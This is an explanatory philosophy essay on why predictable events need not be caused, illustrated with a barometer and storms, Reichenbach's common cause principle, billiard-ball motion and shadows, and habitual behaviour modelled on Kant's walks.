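# Predictability and causation: why predictable behaviour need not be caused, and what this means for explaining agents

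## What is the difference between predicting an event and knowing its cause?

Predicting an event means inferring it from information, while knowing its cause means knowing what brought it about. Often the same fact lets us do both. A cook who sees a flame under a pan of water can predict that the water will boil, and the flame also makes it boil. But a barometer can help us predict a storm without causing it. Its needle falls when air pressure drops, and a storm often follows because the drop in pressure brings the storm too. This is a standard example in the philosophy of causation, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* (2020) traces it to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, writing in 1969.

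Few people would think that a barometer causes the weather it predicts. Prediction and causation are easier to confuse when we can calculate a rolling billiard ball's position from where it was a moment ago, or when neighbours can predict how a person of fixed habits will spend the evening. In such cases, people may be tempted to infer that something caused the event because it was predictable. Whether that inference is valid depends on what predictability and causation are.

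### Predictability is relative to information

An event's predictability is how well someone can infer it from specified information, measured by the event's probability given that information. The probability of Y given X, written P(Y | X), is the probability that both happen divided by the probability that X happens. Information is relevant to an event if it changes the event's probability, even if it doesn't concern a cause of the event.

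Whether an event is predictable depends on the information available to the person predicting it. Suppose three people estimate the chance of a storm the evening before it happens. One knows only how often storms come at that time of year, another has looked at a barometer, and the third is a meteorologist with pressure readings from the whole region. They will give three different probabilities, and all of them may have reasoned without a mistake.

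How useful a clue is also depends on what the predictor already knows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the general form. Suppose S is a sign of a cause C, and C produces an effect E. For someone who already knows that C holds, learning S does not change the probability of E: P(E | C and S) = P(E | C). A meteorologist with good pressure readings does not need the barometer in the hall to forecast the weather, though it is the best evidence anyone else in the house has.

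### Four accounts of causation

No comparably short definition of causation commands agreement. Philosophers have built several accounts, and four of them matter most here.

The regularity account goes back to David Hume in the eighteenth century. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Regularity and Inferential Theories of Causation* (2021) sets out, one event causes another if it comes earlier, lies next to it in space and time, and belongs to a type of event that an event of the other's type always follows. The account posits no hidden power by which the cause produces the effect. (Scholars have disputed since the 1980s whether Hume himself held this view; Millican (2024), in *Hume as Regularity Theorist—After All!*, sides with the traditional reading that he did.)

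David Lewis proposed the best-known counterfactual account of causation in 1973. Its central idea is causal dependence, where an event E depends on a distinct event C if E would not have occurred had C not occurred. Lewis judged what would have happened by comparing how similar possible worlds are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* describes this approach as common to most counterfactual theories.

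On the interventionist account, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the philosopher James Woodward developed, X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y or its probability. An intervention sets a variable from outside, so that its usual causes no longer determine its value.

Wesley Salmon and Phil Dowe instead used physics to explain causation. In a simple version of their process account, a cause must connect to its effect through a continuous physical process that transfers a conserved quantity, such as energy or momentum.

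These accounts disagree about real cases. Suppose a gardener fails to water a plant and the plant dies. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* explains, an interventionist counts the failure as a cause, since changing whether the gardener waters the plant would change whether it dies. A simple process theorist does not, because nothing passes from the gardener to the plant. Neither account counts the barometer as a cause of the storm, since the storm would have come even if someone had jammed the needle, and no process runs from the needle to the clouds.

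Only the regularity account of causation has trouble distinguishing between predicting an event and knowing its cause. It ties causation closely to inference, since anyone who knows that C-events are always followed by E-events can infer an E from a C. But cocks regularly crow before sunrise without causing it. One effect of a cause can also regularly follow another, as a storm would follow a drop in a perfectly reliable barometer. This difficulty did much to make regularity theories unpopular. John Stuart Mill tried to repair the account by requiring the regularity to be a law of nature, but his repair needs a further theory of which regularities are laws.

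The interventionist account is the most convenient one for comparing prediction with causation, because it lets us write both as probabilities. P(Y | X) is the probability of Y given that we observe X. P(Y | do(X)), which uses Pearl's "do" operator, is the probability of Y given that we bring X about by intervening.

### The barometer in numbers

Suppose the pressure is low on 30 per cent of days. The barometer reads low with probability 0.9 when the pressure is low and 0.1 when it is not. A storm comes with probability 0.8 when the pressure is low and 0.1 when it is not. Suppose too that pressure is the only link between the barometer reading and the storm, so that at a given pressure the two vary independently.

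The needle then reads low with probability 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34. A storm comes with probability 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31. To get the probability of a low reading and a storm on the same day, multiply within each kind of day and add: 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.223. Therefore

P(storm | low reading) = 0.223 / 0.34 ≈ 0.66

P(storm | high reading) = (0.31 − 0.223) / (1 − 0.34) ≈ 0.13

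Someone who looks at the needle can therefore revise the probability of a storm from 0.31 to either 0.66 or 0.13. This is a large improvement in prediction, even though the needle has no influence on the weather. The needle helps only because it indicates the pressure. A low reading raises the probability of low pressure from 0.3 to 0.27 / 0.34, or about 0.79, and low pressure makes storms likely.

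Now let someone push the needle down with a finger. The finger has replaced the pressure as the thing that fixes the needle's position, so the position no longer carries any information about the pressure. The storm keeps the probability it had at the start:

P(storm | do(low reading)) = P(storm) = 0.31

But if someone could lower the pressure and leave everything else alone, the probability of a storm would rise to 0.8.

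| What the forecaster knows or does | Probability of a storm |
|---|---|
| Knows only how often storms come | 0.31 |
| Sees the needle low | 0.66 |
| Sees the needle high | 0.13 |
| Forces the needle low | 0.31 |
| Knows that the pressure is low | 0.80 |
| Knows that the pressure is low, and sees the needle high | 0.80 |

The bottom row describes a faulty instrument. A forecaster who knows that the pressure is low should ignore a needle that points to fair weather.

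Moving a barometer's needle counts as an intervention only under certain conditions. If an experimenter measures the air pressure separately and freely chooses to set the needle to match, the needle will still predict storms without causing them. Woodward's definition excludes this case by placing four conditions on whatever sets the variable. It must completely replace the variable's usual causes. It must not affect the outcome by another path, as it would if being given a useless drug cheered patients into recovery. It must not be caused by anything that affects the outcome by another path, which excludes the experimenter's setting because it depends on the air pressure, which also affects storms. Finally, it must leave the other causes of the outcome unchanged.

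Critics have called the account circular because each of these conditions uses the word "cause" or something close to it. Interventionists concede that they cannot reduce causation to anything non-causal, but they reply that the circularity is harmless, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on manipulability. To test whether the needle causes storms, one must already know some causal facts about the finger, but not whether the needle causes storms, and experimenters rely on this whenever they learn something new.

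The philosopher David Papineau thinks interventionists have the order of explanation wrong, but he accepts the contrast between observing and acting. In *Causal inference and the metaphysics of causation*, Papineau (2025) imagines that smoking is harmless and that a genetic factor causes both the urge to smoke and lung cancer. Smoking would still predict cancer, so an insurer would be right to use it to set premiums. But giving up smoking would not reduce a smoker's risk of cancer, just as holding up a barometer's needle would not prevent rain. Papineau adds that ordinary actions seldom count as interventions. For example, household wealth affects both the school parents choose and their child's examination results, so the link between expensive schools and good results overstates how much the schools contribute.

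### How something that is not a cause can predict

One way to predict an event is to infer it from its effects. Doctors do this when they infer an infection from a fever, and geologists do it when they infer an ancient sea from fossil shells. The inferred event is usually in the past, so people wouldn't usually call this prediction, but it has the same form because some information changes the probability of an event. The philosopher of science Hans Reichenbach gave an example in which the change can be calculated. The leading man and leading lady of a small touring theatre company each fall ill now and then. They usually eat together, and on one night in ten the restaurant serves them tainted food. On those nights each independently falls ill with probability 0.8, and on other nights with probability 0.1. If both are ill, the probability that the food was bad rises from 0.1 to about 0.88.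 The illnesses are good evidence that the food was bad, even though they did not cause it to be bad.

The same company illustrates prediction through a common cause, which is one factor that produces two others and so makes each a sign of the other. On an average night the leading man is ill with probability 0.17. Once the manager hears that the leading lady is ill, that probability rises to about 0.43, even though neither actor infected the other. The barometer works in this way too. A less obvious example comes from the history of languages. English words that begin with "f" often have Spanish counterparts that begin with "p", such as "father" and "padre" or "fish" and "pez", so a student who knows the English word can guess the Spanish initial better than chance. Both sounds developed from the same consonant in Proto-Indo-European, the ancestor of the two languages, and neither language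 took its sound from the other.

One event can also help predict another by providing evidence about something fixed that affects both. If a coin of unknown bias lands heads, that is evidence that the next toss will land heads too, although one toss has no influence on the next, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes in discussing causal decision theory. Suppose the coin is equally likely to be one that lands heads 80 per cent of the time or one that does so 20 per cent of the time. Before any toss, the probability of heads is 0.5. After one head, the probability that the coin favours heads is 0.8, and the probability of heads on the next toss is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Placing the coin heads up on the table instead of tossing it would leave the probability at 0.5, because that provides no evidence about the bias.

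Tosses of a particular biased coin are independent of each other. The first toss helps to predict the second only if the predictor doesn't know the bias, and a person who knew it would learn nothing from the first toss. The coin is therefore a purer case than the barometer of how far predictability depends on what the predictor knows. One might object that the coin's uneven weight is a common cause, since it helps to produce every toss. This is partly right, because if someone drew many coins from a mixed bag and tossed each one twice, heads on the first toss would tend to go with heads on the second, and the weighting would explain the correlation.

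### Reichenbach's principle

In *The Direction of Time*, which appeared in 1956 after his death, Reichenbach proposed a general rule about when one event can be a sign of another. Call two events A and B positively correlated if they happen together more often than they would by chance, that is, if P(A and B) > P(A) × P(B). His common cause principle holds that whenever this is so, either A causes B, or B causes A, or some earlier event C causes both. In the case of a common cause he added a precise condition. Given C, A and B must be independent:

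P(A and B | C) = P(A | C) × P(B | C)

A and B must also be independent given that C is absent, and C must make each of them more probable. Reichenbach describes the independence condition by saying that C "screens off" A from B. Once someone knows whether C is present, learning about A doesn't change the probability of B. Low pressure meets this condition in the barometer example. On low-pressure days, a low reading and a storm occur together with probability 0.72, which is the product of their separate probabilities on those days, 0.9 and 0.8.

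The principle lets a scientist infer causal links from statistics, but the inference has limits. The principle applies to kinds of event, so it does not guarantee that the common cause is present on each occasion. On about one in eight of the nights when both actors are ill, the food was fine and the two fell ill separately. A common cause also need not screen off its effects. If the actors also shared a draughty dressing room, their illnesses would remain correlated even among nights when the food was good. And a factor can screen off two events without being their common cause. Papineau lists three arrangements that produce the same pattern: Z may cause both X and Y, X may cause Y by way of Z, or Y may cause X by way of Z. The correlations among X, Y and Z are not enough to tell which arrangement holds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Confusions Involving the Common Cause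 Principle* treats it as a common mistake to assume that every common cause screens off its effects, or that everything that screens off two events is their common cause.

Some correlations also seem to have no causal source. Elliott Sober's example is the sea level in Venice and the price of bread in London, both of which have risen for centuries. Someone who knew only that bread was expensive in some unnamed year could reasonably predict a high sea level in Venice, because expensive bread suggests a recent year. Defenders of Reichenbach's principle answer that measurements from successive years are not independent draws from a stable distribution, so the pattern is not a correlation of the kind he meant. This is reasonable, but the theatre company may fail the same test, because illnesses last more than a day and so one day's record is not independent of the next. Papineau counts the Venetian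 correlation as genuine and restricts the principle to quantities that a certain structure of laws connects. The prediction about Venice is a good one whichever view is right.

Selection can produce a similar effect. Suppose that anxiety and body weight both raise blood pressure and are otherwise unrelated. Among people who all have the same high blood pressure, the calm ones will tend to be heavier, because their blood pressure is more likely to be due to their weight. Within that group, calmness predicts higher weight, although neither causes the other and they share no cause. Quantum physics provides harder exceptions, in which the results of distant measurements are correlated in ways that no common cause could screen off.

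These examples all concern prediction without causation. A cause can also fail to predict its effect, at least when the predictor has only that cause to go on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on decision theory states flatly that "causation entails correlation", but Papineau gives counterexamples. In one, which he takes from Pearl, a bell rings if two fair coins show the same face. Each toss helps to cause the ringing, yet someone who sees only that the first coin landed heads should still give the bell a probability of 0.5, as before. In another, contraceptive pills promote blood clots directly but also prevent pregnancies, which themselves promote clots. If the two influences happened to balance, women on the pill would have clots no more often than other women. Papineau says such an exact balance would be a fluke, but the bell example needs only two fair coins.

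### The modest claim and the strong claim

"Predictable events need not be caused" can mean two things. The modest claim is that we can predict an event from something that does not cause it. The strong claim is that an event can be predictable even if nothing causes it.

The barometer example is enough to establish the modest claim that one event can predict another without causing it. The claim requires only that observing a low reading changes the probability of a storm, while setting the reading low does not. In the worked example, P(storm) is 0.31, P(storm | low reading) is 0.66, and P(storm | do(low reading)) is 0.31. The claim does not depend on which of the four accounts of causation one accepts, unless it is a regularity theory so simple that it counts the cock's crow as a cause of the dawn.

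None of this supports the strong claim. Every storm in the example still has a cause, whether or not the forecaster looks at it. When the pressure is low, that causes the storm, and the occasional storm at normal pressure has some other cause that the model leaves out. The actors fall ill from bad food or from something else. Even in Venice, where no causal link joins the water level and the price of bread, each rise has its own cause. Showing that a predictor did not cause an event leaves open whether something else did.

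If anything, Reichenbach's principle counts against the strong claim. Suppose that an event Y has no cause. Then no earlier event X causes Y, and X and Y have no common cause. Y doesn't cause X either, on the usual assumption that causes precede their effects. So if the principle holds without exception, nothing that happens before an uncaused event can be correlated with it. Only knowing how often events of that kind occur could help a forecaster. Anyone who holds the strong claim must therefore either attribute the event's predictability to that frequency alone or show that the principle fails for the event.

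## Is a billiard ball's motion caused by its earlier motion?

A billiard ball rolling freely across a table is one candidate for something predictable that nothing causes. Suppose that the table is level, that friction is too small to matter, and that the ball is rolling straight away from the left cushion at 2 metres a second. It is now 1.5 metres from that cushion. Its distance from the cushion in metres, t seconds from now, is

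x(t) = 1.5 + 2t

The ball will be 2.5 metres from the cushion half a second from now (t = 0.5), and it was 0.5 metres away half a second ago (t = −0.5).

The same formula gives the ball's past and future positions, and both inferences are equally reliable. But nobody says that the ball's present position caused its earlier one. The ball therefore supports the modest claim, since we can infer its earlier position from something that did not cause it. It also supports the strong claim if nothing, including its present motion, causes it to be 2.5 metres from the cushion later, since its later position would then be predictable and uncaused.

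### The argument from Newton's first law

Aristotle's followers thought that a moving body needs something to keep it moving. They explained the flight of a thrown stone by supposing that the hand also moves the air, which keeps pushing the stone. Newton's first law of motion contradicts their view. A body at rest stays at rest, and a moving body continues in a straight line at the same speed, unless a force changes its motion.

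Newton's second law, F = ma, also implies that a body's velocity stays constant when no force acts on it, since the acceleration a is zero when the force F is zero. The first law therefore looks redundant, and *On the independence problem of Newton's first law* (2025) reviews the attempts to explain why Newton stated it separately. On the usual reading, the first law describes only bodies on which no force acts. In *Forced Changes Only*, Hoek argues that Newton meant the stronger claim that forces compel every change in a body's uniform motion. Neither reading implies that continued motion has no cause, unless one adds that only changes of motion have causes.

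Cummins (1976), in *States, Causes, and the Law of Inertia*, defends this extra step. He says that we describe a system by choosing some variables. The system stays in a single state while none of them changes, and an event or process occurs when one of them does. A cause that changes nothing in a system has no effect in it. In classical mechanics, the variable that describes the motion of a single body is its momentum, its mass times its velocity. The rolling ball's momentum stays the same, so the ball remains in one state, and there is no effect for a cause to produce. Cummins also makes the strong claim about free motion, that a body may predictably reach a certain position "precisely because no causes operate at all".

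Cummins accepts that causes can help to explain the motion. A player's stroke explains why the ball began to roll. If a disk slides steadily over a table on a cushion of gas escaping from its base, the gas explains why friction does not slow it. The stroke caused the motion to begin and the gas caused the friction to disappear, but on his view neither caused the motion to continue.

Anyone could avoid the need for a cause by declaring that a change is not a change, so Cummins supports his view with an argument that he finds in Galileo. A ball that rolls down a ramp onto a level surface keeps moving, although no force now acts along its path. The Aristotelians themselves accepted that an effect stops when its cause stops, so by their own principle the continuing motion is not an effect. Cummins turns this into a general rule: if only one variable in a system is changing, then either something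 outside is affecting the system, or there is a hidden variable, or the changing variable is not really part of the system's state. On the level surface, only the ball's position is changing. Cummins finds the first two explanations implausible, so he concludes that position is not part of the ball's state.

An experiment can also count against the Aristotelian theory. The theory implies that dragging a block up a slope at a steady speed takes a force that exceeds the opposing forces by a small amount, f. It therefore predicts that a ball of the same mass, placed on a slope just steep enough for gravity to pull it downhill with force f, will roll down at the block's steady speed. In fact, the ball accelerates past that speed.

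The same rule creates a difficulty for Newton. A ball on an even slope speeds up steadily while the force on it stays the same, so under the rule, even steady acceleration seems to be a state that needs no cause. Cummins accepts much of this and thinks it favours treating free fall as a natural state, as general relativity does, so that gravity no longer causes motion. Which motions are uncaused therefore depends on which physical theory serves us best.

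Other philosophers have held that free motion is caused in every theory. Fay, in *Mach's Principle and Mach's Hypotheses*, attributes to the physicist Ernst Mach the view that the cause lies in some uniform feature of the surroundings. One hypothesis Mach considered was that the distant stars play a fundamental part in determining the motion. If Mach was right, the ball's motion seems uncaused only because its cause is the same everywhere.

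### The rolling ball under four accounts of causation

Cummins assumes that an effect must be a change in a system's state. None of the main accounts of causation includes that assumption, and under most of them the ball's earlier motion is a cause of its later position.

On the interventionist account, the ball's present velocity is a cause of its later position if intervening on the velocity would change the position. Suppose a player nudges the ball at the 1.5-metre mark and raises its speed from 2 to 2.2 metres a second. Half a second later it will be 2.6 metres from the cushion instead of 2.5, so the velocity is a cause of the position. This holds even though nobody nudges the ball in the original example, just as low pressure causes storms even though nobody sets the pressure.

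The nudge also explains why causation need not work in both directions just because the formula does. If we observed the ball rolling freely at 2.2 metres a second, we would infer that half a second earlier it had been 1.5 − 1.1 = 0.4 metres from the cushion. But if we know that a nudge has just set the speed to 2.2, we should still say 0.5 metres, because the nudge changes only the ball's later positions.

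A defender of the first-law argument could reply that the nudge is a force and causes only the extra 0.1 metres. This describes the nudge fairly, but it doesn't address the interventionist's question of whether the ball's later position depends on how it is moving now.

Lewis's counterfactual account gives a similar result. If the ball had not been rolling past the 1.5-metre mark at 2 metres a second, it would not have been at the 2.5-metre mark half a second later. However, both moments belong to a single roll, and Lewis allows causal dependence only between distinct events. He discusses a similar case in *Postscripts to "Causation"*, in which someone turns up a public address system until it howls from feedback and the howl sustains itself. The howl as a whole does not cause itself, because it is not distinct from itself, but every part except the first is caused by an earlier part. Lewis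 calls this piecemeal causation. In the same way, each stretch of the ball's roll depends on the stretch before it.

A regularity theorist can also accept the earlier motion as a cause, because when nothing interferes, a ball with a given position and velocity is always a little further along a moment later. But the regularity also holds in reverse, and only the stipulation that causes precede their effects rules out the later position as a cause of the earlier one.

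Some process theories require a cause to transfer something to its effect. On these theories, the ball's earlier motion does not cause its later motion, because a freely rolling ball transfers nothing to anything else. Dowe (2009), in *Process Theories of Causation*, objects that they leave out "immanent" causation, in which a thing's earlier stages cause its later ones. Dowe and Salmon include it by calling the moving ball a causal process. Dowe defines this as the path through space and time of an object that possesses a conserved quantity, while Salmon requires the object to transmit that quantity from each stage to the next. Momentum is one such quantity, and a 0.17-kilogram ball rolling at 2 metres a second carries 0.34 units of it all the way across the table.

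But a causal process linking two events is not enough to make one a cause of the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Processes* describes Woodward's objection that we cannot tell from the conserved quantity which features of a process matter to the outcome. If a player chalks the white ball and then uses it to pot the black, an unbroken chain of causal processes links the chalk to the potting, yet the chalk did not make the black go in. We also cannot tell from the definitions which end of the chain is the cause. To determine this, Salmon and Dowe both use Reichenbach's asymmetry in the way common causes produce their effects.

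### The ball's shadow

Suppose a distant lamp casts the ball's shadow on a wall beside the table. The shadow also moves at 2 metres a second, and the formula x(t) = 1.5 + 2t predicts its position as accurately as it predicts the ball's. But if someone briefly erases the shadow by shining a torch on it, the shadow will still reach the 2.5-metre mark half a second later. Its position depends on the ball and the lamp, not on where the shadow was before.

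Salmon calls a sequence of this kind a pseudo-process. He was criticising Russell, who in 1948 had tried to explain causation through "causal lines". A causal line is a series of events in which we can infer something about some events from others, without knowing what is happening elsewhere. Salmon objected that most causal processes in the history of the universe took place with nobody there to infer anything. He also objected that a moving shadow allows reliable predictions too, so Russell's definition does not distinguish it from a moving ball. Salmon (1994) repeats the complaint that Russell used the word "causal" without drawing this distinction carefully.

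Physicists need the distinction too. According to special relativity, no causal process travels faster than light, but a spot of light on a wall can. If a lamp turned once a second and its beam fell on a curved wall as far away as the Moon, the spot would cross the wall at about eight times the speed of light. Reichenbach pointed out that such spots do not violate the theory, because nothing that happens to the spot in one place affects it in the next.

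Salmon's first test for a causal process was whether it could carry a mark. A scratch on the ball is still there when the ball reaches the far cushion, but a patch of red light on a shadow moving along a wall disappears as the shadow moves on. Someone could run along the wall holding a red filter over the shadow, however, so Salmon had to require that the mark persist without further interference. But real causal processes meet interference all the time, and a sound wave cannot exist without the air it moves through. Salmon also described a mark too loosely. During the morning, the shadow of the Sydney Opera House passes the midpoint between the Opera House and the Harbour Bridge, and for some time afterwards it has the new property of being nearer to the Opera House than to the bridge. By Salmon's test this could count as a mark, which would make the shadow a causal process.

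These problems led to the definitions in terms of conserved quantities. A shadow has a shape and a speed but no energy or momentum. Christopher Hitchcock objected that a shadow crossing an electrically charged plate might seem to possess a fixed charge, which is a conserved quantity. Dowe and Salmon answered that the charge belongs to the plate. Critics still dispute whether the definitions can support that answer, but the interventionist test distinguishes the ball from the shadow without it, because changing the ball's position now changes where it will be later, while changing the shadow's does not.

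### The collision and Russell's formula

Hume's favourite example of cause and effect was one billiard ball striking another and setting it moving. Even the first-law argument allows for a cause here, because a force has changed the second ball's velocity. *Freedom, Compulsion, and Causation* (Ismael, 2007) defends Hume's view that our idea of one ball compelling another comes from experiences such as the feeling of pushing and pulling things, and that we wrongly project it onto the balls.

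Russell (1912) went much further in *On the Notion of Cause*, arguing that philosophers should give up the word "cause" because advanced sciences do not use it. For bodies that attract one another by gravity, he wrote, "there is merely a formula". Given the positions and velocities of all the bodies at one moment, the equations fix their positions at every earlier or later moment. The future therefore "determines" the past in the same sense as the past determines the future.

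The collision works in the same way. Suppose ball A, rolling at 2 metres a second, hits an identical stationary ball B head-on, and no energy is lost. A stops, and B moves off at 2 metres a second. The balls swap velocities in any head-on collision of this kind, so we can calculate their velocities after the collision from those before it, or the reverse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in Physics* points out that Newton's laws support both "if the balls had started differently, they would have ended differently" and "if they had ended differently, they must have started differently". If someone struck one of the balls with a hammer at the moment of impact, we would expect the blow to change what happened next. But the equations alone do not explain why we hold the past fixed and let the future vary, instead of the reverse.

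The equations also don't single out A's motion as the cause of B's motion. Fernandes points out in *A Deliberative Approach to Causation* that B's motion also depends on no other ball hitting it. To be certain of the outcome, a physicist needs to know the state of everything that could affect it. In Newton's physics, that means the state of the whole universe at one moment, because there is no limit on how fast an influence can travel.

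Russell attacked the principle "same cause, same effect" by imagining that someone puts a penny into a ticket machine, but an earthquake overturns the machine before the ticket comes out. Inserting the penny therefore doesn't guarantee a ticket. We can add the absence of earthquakes to the cause, and then the absence of everything else that might interfere, but the cause then becomes a state of the world so detailed that it will probably never happen again, and a rule about what always follows it would be useless.

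Russell accepted that stones usually break windows. When one event regularly follows another, he said, the two form a "practically isolated system", meaning that nothing likely to happen elsewhere would disturb the pattern by much. A billiard table in a quiet room is a good example over a second or two, but small errors build up over a long series of collisions. Russell was willing to call the earlier event a cause in this loose sense, but he thought that sciences replace rules like "stones break windows" as they mature.

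### Why causal talk survives

The most influential reply to Russell came from Nancy Cartwright, who argued in 1979 that we need to know about causes to tell effective strategies from ineffective ones. Ismael, in *Causation, Free Will, and Naturalism*, thinks this argument came close to refuting Russell. Her example is bad breath, which is a sign of cancer because smoking causes both. The laws of physics can account for the correlation, but they do not by themselves show that giving up smoking helps prevent cancer and that mints do not.

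Ismael explains that physical laws relate the state of the whole world at one time to its state at another, while causal claims concern the results of interventions. More than one set of causal claims can fit the same laws. She gives the example of a car engine. If the engine were a universe of its own, a rule for calculating its later states from its earlier ones would be enough to predict it. But a mechanic needs to know what will happen if she changes something. Pearl similarly notes that if a model includes the entire universe, nothing remains outside to intervene, so causality disappears from the model.

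On this view, causes matter to people who act, but Fernandes argues that interventionists never explain why such people should care about interventions in particular. They define interventions by strict technical conditions and then assume that human decisions meet them. Papineau's observation that ordinary actions seldom count as interventions strengthens Fernandes's objection. Fernandes's own account starts from decisions. She proposes that A is a cause of B if and only if an agent's deciding on A for the sake of B, while deliberating properly, would be good evidence of B. For example, a player who decides to hit the ball harder so that it will reach the far cushion sooner gains evidence that it will. On her account, causes come before their effects because a decision made in proper deliberation is never evidence for a past outcome that the player might seek.

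Her proposal brings causation closer to prediction than the other accounts do, because it takes a causal relation to correspond to a reliable inference from a decision to an outcome. Many other inferences, such as from the shadow's position now to its position later, do not correspond to anything we could bring about by deciding on it.

Norton (2003) concedes more to Russell. He denies that causation is part of the fundamental content of science, but thinks causal descriptions work well in limited areas. He compares causes to caloric, the fluid that scientists once thought heat was. Modern physics has no such fluid, but heat behaves like one in suitable conditions. On this view, we can reasonably say that one billiard ball made another move, as long as we do not treat that statement as a basic law of nature.

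Norton also gives an example of a motion with no cause. A small mass sits at rest on top of a dome of a particular shape. Newton's equations allow it to stay there for ever, but they also allow it to start sliding at any time and in any direction, with nothing to set it off. Zinkernagel replies in *Causal fundamentalism in physics* that such a motion violates Newton's first law, and other critics would exclude the dome because the force on the mass varies too abruptly near the top. Even if Norton is right, the example does not help the strong claim, because the motion is unpredictable. Nothing about the mass beforehand indicates when it will slide or which way.

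### What the billiard ball can illustrate

The shadow best illustrates the modest claim, which requires only that altering the shadow now would not alter it later. That is true whatever we think about Newton's first law. The shadow does not support the strong claim, because the lamp and the ball cause it to be where it is.

The rolling ball supports the strong claim only if we accept Cummins's assumption that effects are changes of state, together with a physical theory in which steady motion is not such a change. Someone who uses "cause" this way can consistently say that the ball's later position is predictable and uncaused. But if a ball had been rolling for ever, its earlier positions would perfectly predict its later ones, and no stroke could be their common cause. If neither caused the other, Reichenbach's common cause principle would have an exception in one of the simplest motions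 in physics. An interventionist avoids this by counting the earlier motion as a cause, which also fits the ordinary thought that the ball is by the far cushion because of how it was rolling a moment ago.

Russell's argument would make the ball's motion uncaused much more simply, but it would do the same to everything else. If physics contains no causes, then the collision and the storm that follows a fall in pressure are uncaused too. The rolling ball would no longer differ from them, so it could not show that some predictable events have causes while others do not.

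## Does a habit cause the behaviour it lets us predict?

Heinrich Heine wrote in 1834 that the philosopher Immanuel Kant took his daily walk so punctually that when he appeared, the neighbours knew it was half past three. Suppose that a man like this has gone out at half past three on 990 of the last 1,000 afternoons. Neighbours who know only this about him can put the probability that he will do so today at about 0.99, and if they predict his walk each day, they will seldom be wrong.

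The rolling ball and its shadow were equally predictable, but only the ball's later position depended on its own earlier motion. So the neighbours cannot tell from their record whether today's walk depends on the earlier walks or whether something else produces all of them.

Mobile phone records allow much the same kind of forecast for a very large number of people. Song and colleagues (2010), in *Limits of Predictability in Human Mobility*, chose 50,000 users from a set of about 10 million and followed them for three months through the towers that handled their calls. For each user they calculated the entropy of the sequence of places, which measures in bits how uncertain the next place is for someone who knows the sequence so far. If a typical user had moved among the same places at random, the entropy would have been about 6 bits, as if each hour's location were a draw from 2⁶ = 64 equally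 likely places. The actual figure was about 0.8 bits, or fewer than two places. A theorem of information theory, Fano's inequality, converts the entropy S and the number of places N into Π, the highest proportion of correct predictions that any method could achieve:

S = −Π log₂ Π − (1 − Π) log₂ (1 − Π) + (1 − Π) log₂ (N − 1)

With S = 0.8 and N = 64, Π is about 0.93. Song and colleagues found a ceiling near this value for most users, and no user's ceiling was below 0.8. Much of this predictability comes from people staying where they are. Ikanovic and Mollgaard (2017), in *An Alternative Approach to the Limits of Predictability in Human Mobility*, used location data from 604 people to estimate how predictable each person's next destination was, and found a lower ceiling of about 0.71. That is still high, and neither calculation uses any information about why people went where they did.

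### Three explanations of one record

At least three causal structures would produce the walker's record. Perhaps he has got up when the hall clock strikes the half-hour on so many afternoons that the sound now makes him fetch his coat without any decision. Perhaps he decides afresh each day and always reaches the same decision because his reasons stay the same: he has finished his work and he likes the light at that hour. Or perhaps he chooses each day with nothing settling the choice, and has nearly always chosen to go.

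To find out whether the clock or his reasons cause the walk, the neighbours could intervene by stopping the hall clock while he has a watch in his pocket. If the striking triggers the walk, he will still be in his chair at twenty to four. If he goes out for the sake of the light, he will notice the silence, look at his watch and leave on time. Secretly setting all his clocks half an hour fast would be a worse test. He would leave early in both cases, because even if he goes out for the light, he needs a clock to know when to leave.

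They could also pay him to stay in. If he weighs his reasons every afternoon, a large enough sum will keep him at home from the first day. If the clock triggers the walk, he may accept the money, intend to stay in, and still put on his coat to go out. This test is less decisive than stopping the clock, because a man who badly wants the money may watch himself closely enough to override a habit.

| What the neighbours do | If the clock triggers the walk | If he decides afresh for the same reasons | If nothing settles his choice |
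|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | He goes out | He goes out | He has nearly always gone out |
| Stop the hall clock | He stays in or leaves late | He goes out on time | He may do either |
| Pay him to stay in | He may set out by mistake | He stays in | He may do either |

The last column shows that neither test can identify a choice that nothing determines, because such a choice is compatible with whatever he does. If the payment changes how often he goes out, it influences him, but it might not determine what he does on any one day. If neither the clock nor the payment makes a difference, the neighbours have ruled out only those two causes.

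### Habits and brittle glass

If a visitor asks why the man has gone out, a neighbour may answer that it is his habit. A habit is a disposition to repeat an action, acquired by repeating it in stable circumstances. A disposition is a standing tendency to behave in a certain way in certain conditions. Philosophers' usual example is the brittleness of glass.

Gilbert Ryle argued in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) that "it broke because a stone hit it" and "it broke because it was brittle" are different kinds of explanation. The stone's impact was an event that caused the breaking. Calling a pane brittle means that it would shatter if something struck it hard enough, which doesn't describe an event. Ryle compared such statements to tickets that entitle the holder to infer one fact from another. He treated motives the same way. A man who boasts to a stranger out of vanity is someone who seeks admiration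 whenever he sees a chance of it, and meeting the stranger gave him one. No separate inner pang of vanity has to cause the boast. On this view, the walker's habit corresponds to the brittleness and the striking clock to the stone.

Ryle describes the neighbours' position well, since they are entitled to infer, but his account is less satisfying about the glass. When one pane shatters under a blow that another survives, the two presumably differed before anyone struck them. David Armstrong made this argument in *A Materialist Theory of the Mind* (1968) and concluded that brittleness is that difference, a physical state of the glass that causes it to shatter when struck.

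Prior, Pargetter and Jackson (1982), in *Three Theses about Dispositions*, agreed that every disposition has a physical basis of this sort but denied that the disposition and the basis are the same thing. Two materials can both be brittle because of quite different molecular bonds. If brittleness were identical with each kind of bond, the two kinds would be identical with each other, which they are not. The basis and the blow are together enough to cause the shattering, so no other property of the glass, including its brittleness, helps to cause it. By the same reasoning, some state of the walker's brain sends him out when the clock strikes, and his habit, if it is something other than that state, plays no part in causing him to go.

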